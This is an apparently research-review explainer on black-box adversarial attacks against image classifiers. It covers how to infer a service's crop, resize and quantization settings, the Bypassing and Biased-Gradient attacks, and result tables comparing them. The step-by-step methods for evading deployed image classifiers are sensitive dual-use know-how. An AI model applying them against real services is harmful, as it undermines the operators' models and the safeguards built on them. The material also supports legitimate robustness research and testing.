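Repeated trials on one pair are also not fully independent. A wrong guess may affect only an area that has little influence on the model's answer for that photograph, such as a patch of sky, and then every trial is likely to pass. A second pair made from different photographs might fix this, but more trials on the same pair will not. Sitawarin and colleagues used one pair in practice and suggest additional pairs for anyone who wants more confidence.

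### A four-pixel example

Suppose a server receives images of four pixels with values from 0 to 255 and passes only pixels 1 and 3 to the model. The model labels an image "bright" if those two pixels sum to at least 100 and "dark" otherwise. The images (50, 7, 49, 7) and (50, 7, 50, 7) form an unstable pair. They differ only by 1 in pixel 3, but this raises the sum from 99 to 100, so the first is labeled "dark" and the second "bright".

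The table shows one trial for each of three guesses. In each trial, the tester changes only pixels that the server would ignore if the guess were correct.

| Guess | Pixels changed | Images submitted | Sums the model computes | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | (50, 90, 49, 30) and (50, 90, 50, 30) | 99 and 100 | Both survive |
| Keeps 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | (50, 7, 69, 30) and (50, 7, 70, 30) | 119 and 120 | "Dark" becomes "bright" |
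| Keeps 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | (50, 7, 49, 30) and (50, 7, 50, 30) | 99 and 100 | Both survive |

The correct guess passes, and would pass with any other values in pixels 2 and 4. The guess "keeps 1 and 2" fails because the tester raised pixel 3, which the model uses. Lowering pixel 3 would have turned the second image "dark" instead. But if the tester had lowered it in the first image and raised it in the second, neither label would have changed. The wrong guess would then have passed by luck, which repeated trials make less likely.

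The unstable pair already rules out "keeps 1 and 2". Under that guess, the server would turn both original images into (50, 7), and the model could not have given them different labels. A tester can check the whole candidate list this way without further queries. The check is especially useful against nearest-neighbor resizing from 1024 to about 224 pixels, where each candidate keeps only about 5 percent of the pixels, so most wrong candidates will discard the one pixel in which the pair differs and can be ruled out.

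The guess "keeps 1, 2 and 3" is wrong but also passes. Under this guess, the tester changes only pixel 4, which the server ignores, so p is zero and no number of trials will expose the mistake.

### Candidates that hide inside one another

The same thing happens whenever the true preprocessor erases every change that the candidate erases, because the labels then cannot change. The extreme case is the guess that the server does no preprocessing. Under that guess, no two different uploads are equivalent, so the tester has no pre-images to submit and cannot refute it.

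A wrong guess changes a label with at least some probability only if the guessed preprocessor ignores something the server uses. Sitawarin and colleagues say this of any wrong guess, but their procedure for crops relies on wrong guesses that ignore nothing the server uses.

Two candidates are nested when one ignores every change the other ignores, and more. The tester should try the one that ignores more first. In the four-pixel example, the tester starts with candidates that keep one pixel, then two, then three. "Keeps 1" and "keeps 3" both fail, "keeps 1 and 3" passes, and the tester stops before reaching "keeps 1, 2 and 3". In the opposite order, an algorithm that returns the first passing candidate would give the wrong answer.

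Quantization can also produce nested candidates. If a server reduces 8-bit values to 4 bits by discarding the last four binary digits, a tester who guesses 6 bits will change only the last two digits. The server discards those anyway, so the wrong guess passes.

The tester also cannot tell whether the preprocessor discards a pixel or the model has learned to ignore it, but this makes little difference to an attack, since changing the pixel is useless in both cases. The ambiguity arises because the labels depend on the whole pipeline. For the same reason, the method cannot detect steps that lose no information, such as rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1.

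### Crop sizes by halving, resize settings one by one

A tester can find the size of a central crop by binary search, because each larger crop contains all the smaller ones. Suppose a server crops a 256 by 256 upload to 224 by 224. The tester guesses a size and changes only the pixels outside the central square of that size. If the guess is 224 or larger, the server discards all the changed pixels and neither label changes. If it is smaller, some of the changed pixels reach the model and a label probably changes. The result therefore shows whether the guess was too small.

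If the crop size is an even number of pixels, there are 128 possibilities, and seven guesses are enough to identify the right one. The guesses 128 and 192 fail, 224 passes, and then 208, 216, 220 and 222 fail. The crop size is 224, the smallest size that passes.

This search can return the wrong size if a test passes by chance. If both labels happened to survive at 208, for example, the tester would try only smaller sizes, see them all fail and settle on 208. Retesting the final answer with fresh pre-images would probably reveal the mistake.

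Resize settings have no such sequence. For example, a nearest-neighbor method that keeps the first pixel of each block shrinks a row of 12 pixels to three by keeping pixels 1, 5 and 9, and to four by keeping pixels 1, 4, 7 and 10. If the true size is one of these and the tester guesses the other, some changes reach the model in either case. A changed label therefore shows that the guess is wrong but not whether it was too large or too small, so the tester has to try the sizes one at a time.

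A few resize settings are still nested. Shrinking the same row to six pixels keeps pixels 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, which include all those kept when shrinking to three. A guess of six would pass on a server that shrinks to three, so here too the smaller size should be tested first.

If nothing is known about the system, Sitawarin and colleagues suggest trying every size from 200 to 800 pixels, the range that image classifiers use. With two interpolation methods, this makes 1,202 candidates. They also compiled a shorter list of typical settings, defined as those used by at least two different models. The list has seven sizes (224, 248, 256, 288, 299, 384 and 512 pixels), each with bilinear and bicubic interpolation. Trying only these 14 candidates instead of the full range cut the measured number of queries more than tenfold.

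The upload size matters too, because different scaling methods can give the same result at certain sizes. According to Quiring and colleagues, the scaling functions in OpenCV, a widely used image library, and TensorFlow, a neural network library, effectively become nearest-neighbor scaling when the reduction factor is an odd whole number. Reducing a 672-pixel upload to 224 pixels gives a factor of three, so the center of each new pixel falls exactly on the center of an old one, and bilinear interpolation gives that old pixel all the weight. A tester who used only 672-pixel uploads could not tell the interpolation methods apart and might choose the wrong one for photographs of other sizes. Uploads 1024 pixels wide avoid the problem, since 1024 has no odd divisor other than 1.

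### Several steps in a row

If a server applies t₁ and then t₂, the label is f(t₂(t₁(x))). Sitawarin and colleagues identify the steps one at a time. They first treat t₂ as part of the unknown model, which leaves t₁ as the only preprocessor to identify. If their guess for t₁ is right, the pre-images are identical after the first step, so the later steps cannot make them differ.

Once t₁ is known, the next step is to identify t₂. The greedy search now runs t₁ followed by the candidate for t₂ and keeps only changes that leave the combined output the same. The same unstable pair still works because it was built for the whole pipeline.

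When two preprocessing steps give the same result in either order, a tester can't tell from the labels which comes first. Cropping and quantization are an example, because quantization treats each pixel separately. A tester looking for the first step could find either one, which does no harm because both orders describe the same pipeline.

Cropping and resizing can also be done in the opposite order if the sizes are adjusted. For example, a server might resize a 1024 by 1024 photograph to 256 by 256 and then crop the central 224 by 224. Cropping the original to 896 by 896 and then resizing to 224 by 224 gives nearly the same result, since both remove 64 original pixels from each side and shrink the rest fourfold. The tester can therefore find the crop first, with a binary search on the upload, and then look for the resize setting.

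The match is only approximate. Bicubic interpolation near the edge of the picture uses neighboring pixels that the early crop would already have removed. The sizes also may not divide evenly. On a 1000-pixel upload, the equivalent crop is 875 pixels wide, so it would have to remove 62.5 pixels from each side.

An attacker who identifies the pipeline using uploads of one size may also get it wrong for images of another size. At 1024 pixels, a server that always crops to 896 before resizing is nearly indistinguishable from one that resizes to 256 before cropping. At 2048 pixels, the first server still keeps only the central 896 pixels, while the second in effect keeps 1792. Repeating the crop search with a second upload size would distinguish the two.

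### An earlier approach with hidden pictures

In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) inferred the scaling settings of commercial services using camouflage images, which look like one thing at full size and another after scaling. Such images are possible because the scaling method uses only a few of the original's pixels, so changing those pixels controls the scaled result and leaves most of the original intact.

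To hide a picture that appears when an image is scaled, Xiao and colleagues write scaling as L·X·R, where X is the original image and the matrices L and R contain the weights for combining its rows and columns. They then search for the smallest change to X that makes the scaled result match the chosen picture. The weights depend on the scaling method and the target size, so a picture hidden for one setting should not appear under another.

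This makes camouflage images useful as probes. Xiao and colleagues divided a blank white image of 1024 by 1024 pixels into four regions and hid a different animal in each: a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat. Each animal was meant to appear under one scaling setting. If the service labeled the image a zebra, it probably used the setting for the zebra.

The search covered 100 sizes from 201 to 300 pixels, two libraries (OpenCV and Pillow) and three interpolation methods, for a total of 600 settings. Each probe tested four settings, so the search used 150 probes and took at most several minutes. Hiding more animals in each image would reduce the number of probes, but the animals would be smaller and harder for the service to recognize.

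Xiao and colleagues tested services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, and inferred that all four used scaling methods from OpenCV. Two services appeared to use bilinear scaling to 224 pixels, one bilinear scaling to 227 and one bicubic scaling to 256.

Xiao and colleagues had only indirect evidence that the settings they inferred were right, because the true settings were not public. They used the inferred settings to hide a sheep in each of 935 photographs. Three services labeled all the photographs as a sheep or goat, and the fourth tagged more than 60 percent of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. This would be unlikely if the settings were far off. Sitawarin and colleagues could check their answers directly because they tested models on Hugging Face, where most models come with a public description of their preprocessing.

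If the model recognizes the hidden zebra on a white background, that single query is strong evidence, and the tester doesn't need an unstable pair. But hidden pictures work only for scaling, and only for some kinds of scaling. Pillow's bilinear filter averages all the pixels in an area, so a picture hidden for 224 pixels should also be visible at 225, and the probe could not distinguish the two sizes. Xiao and colleagues also warn that cropping or filtering before the scaling step can spoil a camouflage image. A guess-and-check tester can add crops, filters and compression to the candidate list if there is a way to find pre-images for them.

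### Why this is far easier than copying the model

Identifying a preprocessor is a narrow form of model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a hidden system from its answers. Researchers have recovered entire neural networks this way, but according to Sitawarin and colleagues, those earlier methods needed 64-bit inputs and outputs, while an image service accepts 8-bit files and returns a label. The methods also used between 1,000 and 10 million queries on a network with only about 1,000 parameters.

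Extraction has since become possible from hard labels alone. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) introduced the first method whose number of queries and computing time both grow polynomially with the size of the network. The previous hard-label attack had been demonstrated on networks of at most four neurons. A follow-up, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), showed that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack. Finding an input that makes such a neuron inactive becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks.

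The query counts remain very high. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, attacked a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Recovering the first layer's weights, up to their signs, took about 21 million queries, and the second layer took about 1.8 billion. They used about 4.9 billion queries on the third layer and recovered 26 of its 64 neurons.

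In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted complete trained networks from labels. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 percent of random inputs. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attacker had to know the architecture and be able to submit arbitrary real numbers, which the target processed at high precision.

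These attacks need the precision because they look for places where the decision boundary bends, which happens when a neuron switches on or off. Locating a bend and measuring its angle requires steps much finer than the 1/255 of an 8-bit image. The two images in an unstable pair only have to fall on opposite sides of the boundary, and 8-bit precision is enough for that.

Identifying a preprocessor also requires much less information than recovering a classifier's parameters. Choosing among 1,202 resize settings takes at least 11 yes-or-no answers, even with perfectly chosen questions, while a typical image classifier has millions of parameters, each with many possible values. Guess and check uses more than 11 queries because most of them eliminate only one candidate, but the total stays in the dozens or hundreds. Sitawarin and colleagues also point out that the tester has to identify the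 preprocessor only once and can then use the result for every image.

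## Adapting the attack once the preprocessor is known

A tester who has identified the preprocessor can run it on their own computer and see how much of a change to the image reaches the model. Sitawarin and colleagues use this knowledge in two attacks. The Bypassing Attack searches among small images that pass through the preprocessor unchanged, then converts the result into a full-size image. The Biased-Gradient Attack works on the full-size image but corrects each estimated direction for what the preprocessor removed. Both attacks reuse an existing decision-based attack, such as HSJA or QEBA, and need only hard labels.

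According to the paper's abstract, these attacks "recover the same efficacy as when attacking the model alone". The published results support this for cropping and nearest-neighbor resizing, less so for other preprocessors, and least for chains of several steps.

### Attacking the small image first

Suppose a server reduces photographs from 1024 by 1024 pixels to 224 by 224. The Bypassing Attack then has four steps.

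1. Run the resizing on the photograph locally, which gives a 224 by 224 image.
2. Run an ordinary decision-based attack on that small image, uploading 224 by 224 images as queries. The server's resizing leaves them alone, so the model receives exactly what the tester sent.
3. Stop with a slightly altered small image that gets a wrong label.
4. Among all full-size images that the resizing turns into exactly this altered small image, find the one closest to the original photograph.

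The last step takes no queries. The resulting photograph will get the wrong label because the model receives the same small image as in step 3.

For a crop, step 4 puts the altered center back into the original border. This minimizes the distance from the original image, because the model has to receive those center values and the unchanged border adds nothing to the distance.

A resize to 256 pixels followed by a crop to 224 can also be bypassed, although the chain is not idempotent. The tester uploads 256 by 256 images with the attack's 224 by 224 image in the middle and any border around it. After the attack, the tester undoes the crop and then the resize.

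Sitawarin and colleagues note that the method works only if the preprocessor is idempotent, or at least leaves suitably prepared uploads unchanged, and its output can vary continuously. Quantization fails the second condition. Each value in an image that passes through 4-bit quantization unchanged can take only 16 levels, so HSJA can't make the small steps it relies on.

### The smallest change to the full-size image

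For resizing, step 4 has an exact solution. Let x be the original photograph, x_m = Mx its small version, and x_adv the altered small image. The tester needs a change r to the photograph such that M(x + r) = x_adv, or

Mr = x_adv − x_m.

This system has many more unknowns than equations, so it has infinitely many solutions. The shortest one contains nothing that the resizing would ignore, which means that it is a combination of the rows of M, r = Mᵀk for some vector k. Substituting this into the equation gives k = (MMᵀ)⁻¹(x_adv − x_m), and therefore

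r = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹(x_adv − x_m) = M⁺(x_adv − x_m).

The matrix M⁺ is the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse of M. Any other solution equals r plus some change n that the resizing erases. Since n is perpendicular to r, the squared length of r + n is the sum of their squared lengths, so r is the shortest solution.

The drawback appears even when the preprocessor reduces just two pixels to one. Suppose the attack on the small image must raise the single pixel by 0.1.

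If the resizing keeps the first pixel and drops the second, M = (1, 0) and M⁺ is the column (1, 0). The first pixel rises by 0.1, the second stays the same, and the change has length 0.1.

If the resizing averages the two pixels, M = (½, ½), so MMᵀ = ½ and M⁺ is the column (1, 1). To raise the average by 0.1, M⁺ raises both pixels by 0.1, a change of length √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.141. Raising only the first pixel by 0.2 would produce the same average, but the change would have length 0.2.

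The tester can obtain M without knowing a library's resizing formula. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest setting one pixel of a blank image to 1, resizing the image and recording the output, then repeating this for every pixel. The tester computes M⁺ once and can reuse it for every photograph of the same size.

The formula ignores the pixel range. If the two averaged pixels start at 1.0 and 0.6, it gives 1.1 and 0.7, but an image file can't store 1.1. The first pixel has to stay at 1.0 and the second has to rise to 0.8, which makes the L2 norm of the change 0.2 instead of 0.141. This problem can't arise with nearest-neighbor resizing, because each kept pixel takes its value directly from the altered small image.

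The formula may also reduce the changes made by an attack already run without knowing the preprocessor. If unaware HSJA spreads its changes evenly over a 1024-pixel upload, as its distance of 16.5 under nearest resizing suggests, restoring the dropped pixels to their original values would leave a change of about 3.6 without affecting the label. This is an arithmetic prediction, and Sitawarin and colleagues' tables contain no such test. It suggests that with nearest resizing, knowing the preprocessor helps mainly by letting the attacker remove useless changes, rather than by making each query more informative.

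### Correcting the direction when the stage cannot be bypassed

HSJA estimates a direction by attributing each label to the random change made to the upload. Quantization makes this attribution wrong. For example, a server that rounds to 4 bits has levels one fifteenth apart. If a random change raises two pixel values, 0.49 and 0.20, by 0.02 each, the first now rounds to 0.533 instead of 0.467, while the second still rounds to 0.20. The model's input changes by 0.067 in the first value and not at all in the second, but an attack that ignores quantization attributes the resulting label equally to both.

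The Biased-Gradient Attack records what the model received instead. For each random direction u_b and step size δ, it computes

u′_b = (t(x + δu_b) − t(x)) / ‖t(x + δu_b) − t(x)‖,

which is the direction of the change after preprocessing. Here x is the attack's current image. The attack then averages these directions with the same +1 or −1 from each label as before:

v′ = (1/B) · Σ φ_b · u′_b.

Sitawarin and colleagues call the estimate biased because the u′_b now concentrate in directions where the preprocessor lets changes through, instead of spreading evenly over all directions.

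The estimate v′ is a direction in the processed image. To convert it to a direction in the uploaded image, the attack multiplies v′ by the transpose of t's matrix of derivatives, which measure how strongly each processed value responds to each uploaded value. For resizing, the result is Mᵀv′. Quantization and JPEG involve rounding, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Sitawarin and colleagues use smooth approximations of both for this step.

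The attack uploads the preprocessed trial image t(x + δu_b) instead of x + δu_b. If t is idempotent, the model receives the same image either way. The improvement comes entirely from recording more accurately how the image changed.

Neural compressors are not idempotent, so if the tester uploads a trial image that is already compressed, the server's second compression changes it again, and the tester's record no longer matches what the model received. The tester could in principle avoid this by uploading the unprocessed trial image and running t only locally to compute u′_b.

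The recovery phase also differs from that of the Bypassing Attack, since quantization and JPEG have no pseudo-inverse. The tester searches by gradient descent for an upload z that minimizes

‖z − x_o‖² + λ‖t(z) − x_adv‖²,

where x_o is the original photograph and x_adv is now the target in processed space. A small λ favors closeness to the photograph, and a large one favors closeness to the target. The tester looks for the smallest λ at which the server still gives a wrong label, using a binary search of ten steps with one query each. The result doesn't have to match the target exactly, because all the tester needs is the wrong label.

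### Scaling-aware noise sampling

An earlier attack, from *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021), also uses knowledge of the resizing, but only to change how it draws its random directions. The attack still runs on full-size images. Its sampling method, scaling-aware noise sampling (SNS), draws a random pattern u the size of the model's input, then looks for a full-size pattern that the resizing would turn into u.

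Solving that problem exactly for every random direction takes too much computation, so SNS takes a single gradient step toward the solution. For a linear resize, this gives Mᵀu, up to a constant factor. The resulting direction changes only pixels that affect the model, which is enough because u was random. On 50 face photographs, Gao and colleagues measured distances after 10,000 queries of 1.68 for the exact version and 1.72 for the approximate one.

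With untargeted HSJA and nearest-neighbor resizing from 1024 pixels, SNS does nearly as well as the Bypassing Attack, with a distance of 3.9 compared with 3.7. In the targeted version, SNS does much worse, with a distance of 112.6 compared with about 33.

The starting image probably explains much of this gap. A targeted attack starts from a photograph of another class, which differs from the original in every pixel, including those that the resizing drops. SNS never adds changes to the dropped pixels, but the differences already there shrink only when the binary search blends the image with the original. This would also explain why the distance for untargeted SNS falls from 12.4 when HSJA's step size γ is 1,000 to 4.8 at 10,000 and 3.9 at 100,000. Longer steps move the image further from the boundary, so each binary search blends in more of the original.

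Changes to unimportant pixels also hinder attacks on other systems. *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* reports that with few queries, small random tests give reliable directions for only a small set of important pixels, and the directions for the rest are mostly chance. Its method estimates each pixel's importance from the size of the change so far and scales down the noise in less important regions. A tester who knows that the server drops a pixel can restore that pixel's original value immediately, without estimating its importance.

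SNS combines poorly with QEBA because it replaces QEBA's smooth patterns, which are that attack's main advantage, with its own. When images are bilinearly resized from 1024 pixels, QEBA needs a distance of 111.6 with SNS, but only 90.3 without any knowledge of the resizing.

### Results for single preprocessors

The table gives the adversarial distances that Sitawarin and colleagues report for ResNet-18 at the best settings tested. Without a preprocessor, the distance is 3.6 for untargeted HSJA and 19.1 for targeted QEBA. A dash means the method does not apply or the paper's detailed tables give no figure.

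| Preprocessor | HSJA, SNS | HSJA, Bypassing | HSJA, Biased-Gradient | QEBA, SNS | QEBA, Bypassing | QEBA, Biased-Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 3.7 | 3.6 | – | 31.5 | 19.6 | – |
| Nearest, 1024 to 224 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 32.2 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| Bicubic, 1024 to 224 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 55.7 | 23.8 | 28.1 |
| Bilinear, 1024 to 224 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 111.6 | 30.0 | 36.4 |
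| Bilinear, 256 to 224 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 29.0 | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| Quantization, 8 bits | 4.6 | – | 3.9 | 35.0 | – | 20.6 |
| Quantization, 6 bits | 5.9 | – | 3.9 | 43.7 | – | 23.3 |
| Quantization, 4 bits | 6.4 | – | 3.1 | 57.2 | – | 28.8 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 2.4 | – | 2.8 | 24.7 | – | 19.2 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 7.3 | – | 2.3 | 47.2 | – | 21.9 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 2.7 | – | 1.5 | 44.6 | – | 26.1 |

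The claim of full recovery holds for cropping and nearest resizing, where the informed distances for both attacks are within a few percent of those on the bare model. With 8-bit quantization, they are within about 8 percent. The quantization row is the best guide to a real service because real uploads are usually 8-bit files, while the cropping and resizing experiments treat pixel values as continuous.

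Adapting an attack to the preprocessor doesn't always fully restore its performance. For bilinear resizing from 1024 pixels, the Bypassing Attack cuts HSJA's distance from 25.5 to 6.0, which is still 1.7 times the 3.6 it reaches on the bare model. Targeted QEBA also stays well short of its bare-model performance under coarse quantization, with a distance of 28.8 at 4 bits.

With targeted QEBA, the Biased-Gradient Attack also beat SNS on the two other networks. It reached a distance of 32.3, compared with 117.7 for SNS, on EfficientNetV2-Tiny behind nearest-neighbor resizing, and 48.1, compared with 76.6, on DEIT3-Small behind JPEG at quality 60.

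### Why averaging leaves a cost

The pseudo-inverse explains the shortfall for bilinear resizing. If one output pixel depends on several uploaded pixels with weights w, and no other output pixel uses them, then changing the output by s requires a change to the uploaded pixels with norm at least s/‖w‖. For bilinear resizing, the squared length of the weights along one axis is again (1 − a)² + a², where a is the output pixel's position between two originals. The average of 1/((1 − a)² + a²) over all positions is π/2. Over two axes, the squared norm of the required change averages (π/2)² times s², so a change that spreads evenly over the small image should grow by a factor of π/2, or about 1.57.

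The measurements agree closely. For the six combinations of attack and goal other than targeted HSJA, the Bypassing Attack's distance under bilinear resizing from 1024 pixels is 1.53 to 1.62 times its distance under nearest resizing. Targeted HSJA is excluded because its published figures conflict. Nearly all the remaining gap therefore comes from having to change an average of pixels, and a better search algorithm could remove little of it.

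The calculation predicts a much larger distance for resizing that averages every pixel. If each output pixel is the plain average of a 4 by 4 block, the weights are all 1/16 and ‖w‖ = 1/4, so any change to the output requires an input change four times as large. For a reduction from 1024 to 224 pixels, the factor would be about 4.57, and HSJA's distance would be 16.5 even with perfect knowledge of the preprocessor. A tester should therefore not expect a distance of 6.0 against a server that resizes with Pillow, whose filters use the whole area.

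Gao and colleagues tested attacks with full access to the network against OpenCV's area scaling, which takes plain averages, and Pillow's linear filter. Knowing the scaling gave the attacker no advantage in either case, as measured by distance divided by the scaling ratio. They also gained nothing against a filter that replaces pixels with randomly chosen neighbors before scaling, because the filter gives every pixel the same weight on average.

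### An independent check, after undoing a division

That measure makes the main results of Gao and colleagues seem to contradict those of Sitawarin and colleagues. Gao and colleagues report that attacking the whole pipeline works significantly better than attacking the bare model, while Sitawarin and colleagues find that a preprocessor never helps an unaware attacker and, at best, hinders an informed one only a little. If a server reduces a 672 by 672 image to 224 by 224, the measure divides the attack's distance by three before the pipeline attack is compared with the attack on the bare model.

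Multiplying the reported distances by the scaling ratio removes nearly all of the difference. One experiment used HSJA to attack a 34-layer ResNet that classifies whether the mouth in a face photograph is slightly open. After 10,000 queries, the median distance was 5.26 on the bare model. With SNS, it was 1.73 for 672-pixel uploads and 1.03 for 1120-pixel uploads, which become 5.19 and 5.15 when multiplied by their ratios of three and five. After 20,000 queries, the bare model's distance was 3.58, and the SNS distances were 3.51 and 3.50 after the same multiplication.

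Gao and colleagues' results therefore independently support the claim of full recovery, on a different network and with different images. But they tested an easy case, because they used OpenCV's linear scaling with reduction factors of three and five, and at those factors it is effectively nearest-neighbor scaling.

Their divided measure instead gives the size of the change per uploaded pixel. An informed attack on a 1024 by 1024 photograph needs the same total change as on the small image, but the photograph has 21 times as many pixels, so the average change per pixel is smaller and may be harder to see. With nearest resizing, however, the change is confined to isolated pixels, each changed as much as in the small image.

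They also ran HSJA against a commercial image-tagging service, on 100 photographs with 3,000 queries each. By their measure, SNS brought the median distance to 1.92, compared with 7.42 for the attack on small images. The median for the attack on small images was lower after 2,000 queries, at 6.64. More queries should not make the result worse, so these medians are rough.

### A joint search or two separate steps

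Gao and colleagues considered a two-step attack much like the Bypassing Attack and rejected it. They ran HSJA on the small image, then used an image-scaling attack to hide the result in the full-size photograph. On their ImageNet photographs, SNS with 5,000 queries did better than this two-step attack with 20,000.

The two groups probably disagree because their second steps differ in precision. Gao and colleagues used an image-scaling attack, which finds a full-size image whose small version is close but not identical to the target. Decision-based attacks stop very near the decision boundary, so a slight mismatch can restore the correct label. The pseudo-inverse reproduces the target exactly, apart from rounding and the limits of the pixel range. With exact recovery, the two-step attack does at least as well as SNS in most of Sitawarin and colleagues' comparisons.

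The joint search has the advantage with preprocessors such as the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood and can't be written as a matrix. Gao and colleagues give the example of three pixels with values 1, 2 and 3. Raising the 2 to 3 raises the median to 3, but raising it further has no effect because another pixel is now the median. An attack that keeps raising it makes the change to the image larger without changing the filter's output.

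To attack through the median filter, Gao and colleagues compute directions as if it took a weighted average of the values between the 20th and 80th percentiles. The attack then changes several pixels together, which shifts the median. After 10,000 queries on the ImageNet photographs, this reduced the median distance from 6.01 to 1.24, compared with 1.78 for the bare model. Without the division by three, 1.24 becomes 3.72, about twice the distance on the bare model. So even an attacker who knows about the filter has to change the image more in total, although Gao and colleagues count the filter among the defenses they circumvented.

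### When bypassing makes the attack worse

The Bypassing Attack sometimes does worse than an attack that ignores the resizing, although Sitawarin and colleagues write that it is always preferable. In their table, with bilinear resizing from 256 to 224 pixels, untargeted HSJA needs a distance of 6.1 with the Bypassing Attack and 5.1 when unaware of the resizing. Sign-OPT also does worse with the Bypassing Attack, at 9.9 against 7.8.

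The Bypassing Attack searches for the smallest change to the downsized image, which need not correspond to the smallest change to the uploaded image. When the image is only slightly downsized, the two can differ greatly because neighboring output pixels depend on some of the same uploaded pixels.

Suppose the preprocessor turns three uploaded pixels into two outputs, where the first is the average of pixels 1 and 2 and the second is the average of pixels 2 and 3. Raising both outputs by 0.1 requires changing the upload by at least 0.163 in L2 norm, because raising pixel 2 raises both outputs. Raising one output by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 requires at least 0.283, because changing pixel 2 moves both outputs in the same direction, so pixels 1 and 3 have to change by 0.2 each. The two changes are the same size in the small image, so the Bypassing Attack does not favor the one that requires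 the smaller change to the upload.

HSJA's random noise differs between many neighboring pixels, so the attack often ends up with changes that require large changes to the uploaded image. QEBA's smooth patterns mostly shift neighboring pixels in the same direction, and with QEBA the Bypassing Attack does slightly better than the attack that is unaware of the preprocessor (21.5 against 21.9). The Biased-Gradient Attack measures distance on the uploaded image throughout and brings untargeted HSJA down to 3.4.

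If the reduction is large, a tester can therefore start with the Bypassing Attack, which is simpler and doesn't require approximating the preprocessor. If the reduction is mild and uses averaging, the Biased-Gradient Attack is safer.

### JPEG at quality 60

The Biased-Gradient Attack with untargeted HSJA needs a distance of only 1.5 when the preprocessor is JPEG at quality 60. This looks too good, since the same algorithm needs more than twice that distance without a preprocessor. Sitawarin and colleagues don't explain the result, and their conference slides repeat the figure.

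The distance falls steadily as JPEG compression gets stronger, from 2.8 at quality 100 to 2.3 at quality 80 and 1.5 at quality 60. Under 4-bit quantization it is 3.1, which is also below the bare model's distance. Targeted QEBA, however, stays above its bare-model distance at every JPEG quality.

Rounding could produce such a result. With 4-bit levels, raising a value from 0.499 to 0.501 changes what the model receives by 0.067, more than 30 times the 0.002 change in the input. JPEG rounds more coarsely at lower quality, which could have the same effect. An attacker who knows the preprocessor could look for values just short of a rounding threshold and push them over it.

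Compression might also move the original photographs closer to the decision boundary, or change some of their labels before the attack begins. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier* found that compressed images were easier to attack, though in that study the attacker made the changes after compression. The published averages can't separate these explanations. A tester could tell them apart by recording the label of each compressed original and measuring the size of the final change before and after compression.

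Until someone does this, the figure of 1.5 is poor evidence that compression makes a deployed system weaker. It does show that an attack on the pipeline can succeed at a smaller distance than an attack on the bare model.

### Chains of several steps

Sitawarin and colleagues bypass a chain of preprocessors if every step in it can be bypassed. Otherwise, they treat the chain as a single preprocessor and apply the Biased-Gradient Attack to it, as they did for all three chains they tested with targeted QEBA.

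| Chain | Unaware | Biased-Gradient | Biased-Gradient, times bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, quantize to 8 bits | 122.4 | 97.9 | 5.1 |
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG quality 60 | 283.1 | 153.7 | 8.0 |
| Resize 512 to 224, quantize to 6 bits | 89.8 | 49.0 | 2.6 |

Knowing the preprocessor improves the attack in each case, but the distance remains far above the 19.1 needed on the bare model. For the first chain, which is the closest to an ordinary image service, the distance falls by only a fifth.

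The individual steps don't seem to account for this. An informed QEBA attack ends at a distance of 20.6 against 8-bit quantization alone and 19.6 against the crop alone. Bilinear resizing from 1024 to 224 pixels gives the largest distance of the three, at 30.0. If these effects multiplied, the first chain would need a distance somewhere above 30, but it needs 97.9.

Handling the steps of the chain separately may therefore work better than treating it as one block. A tester could upload 256 by 256 images with a fixed border to bypass the resizing and the crop, and use the Biased-Gradient Attack only for the quantization. The recovery would then undo the steps in reverse order. The published experiments do not include this combination, so the improvement is plausible but untested.

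For neural compression, the slides report that the distance fell from 33.8 to 12.6, so the Biased-Gradient Attack can help even when the preprocessor is not idempotent. This result cannot show full recovery, because the experiments used 256 by 256 images and there is no distance for the bare model at that size to compare with.

### Knowledge does not replace tuning

The Bypassing Attack operates on an ordinary 224 by 224 image, so its default settings work again, a practical advantage that the best-case distances don't show. Behind nearest resizing from 1024 pixels, HSJA reaches a distance of 3.8 at the default γ of 10, nearly its best result. The γ of 100,000 that suits the unaware attack gives 8.0 here, so a tester who tuned an attack before identifying the preprocessor should discard those settings.

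The Biased-Gradient Attack still has to be tuned. Behind JPEG at quality 60, its untargeted HSJA version needs a distance of 22.2 with default settings and 1.5 with the best ones. An attack that ignores the preprocessor needs 9.2 with good settings, which is less than the Biased-Gradient Attack needs with default settings. At quality 100, the untuned Biased-Gradient Attack needs 28.9, five times as much as an untuned attack that ignores the preprocessor.

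Another claim by Sitawarin and colleagues, that even the least efficient informed attack outperforms every unaware one, does not hold for every preprocessor. It is true of nearest resizing from 1024 pixels, where the weakest informed attack, Sign-OPT, needs 5.8 and the best unaware attack needs 16.5. For the crop, however, informed Sign-OPT also needs 5.8, while unaware HSJA needs only 4.2. Knowing the preprocessor matters more than the choice of algorithm when the preprocessor removes a lot of the image, and less when it removes little.

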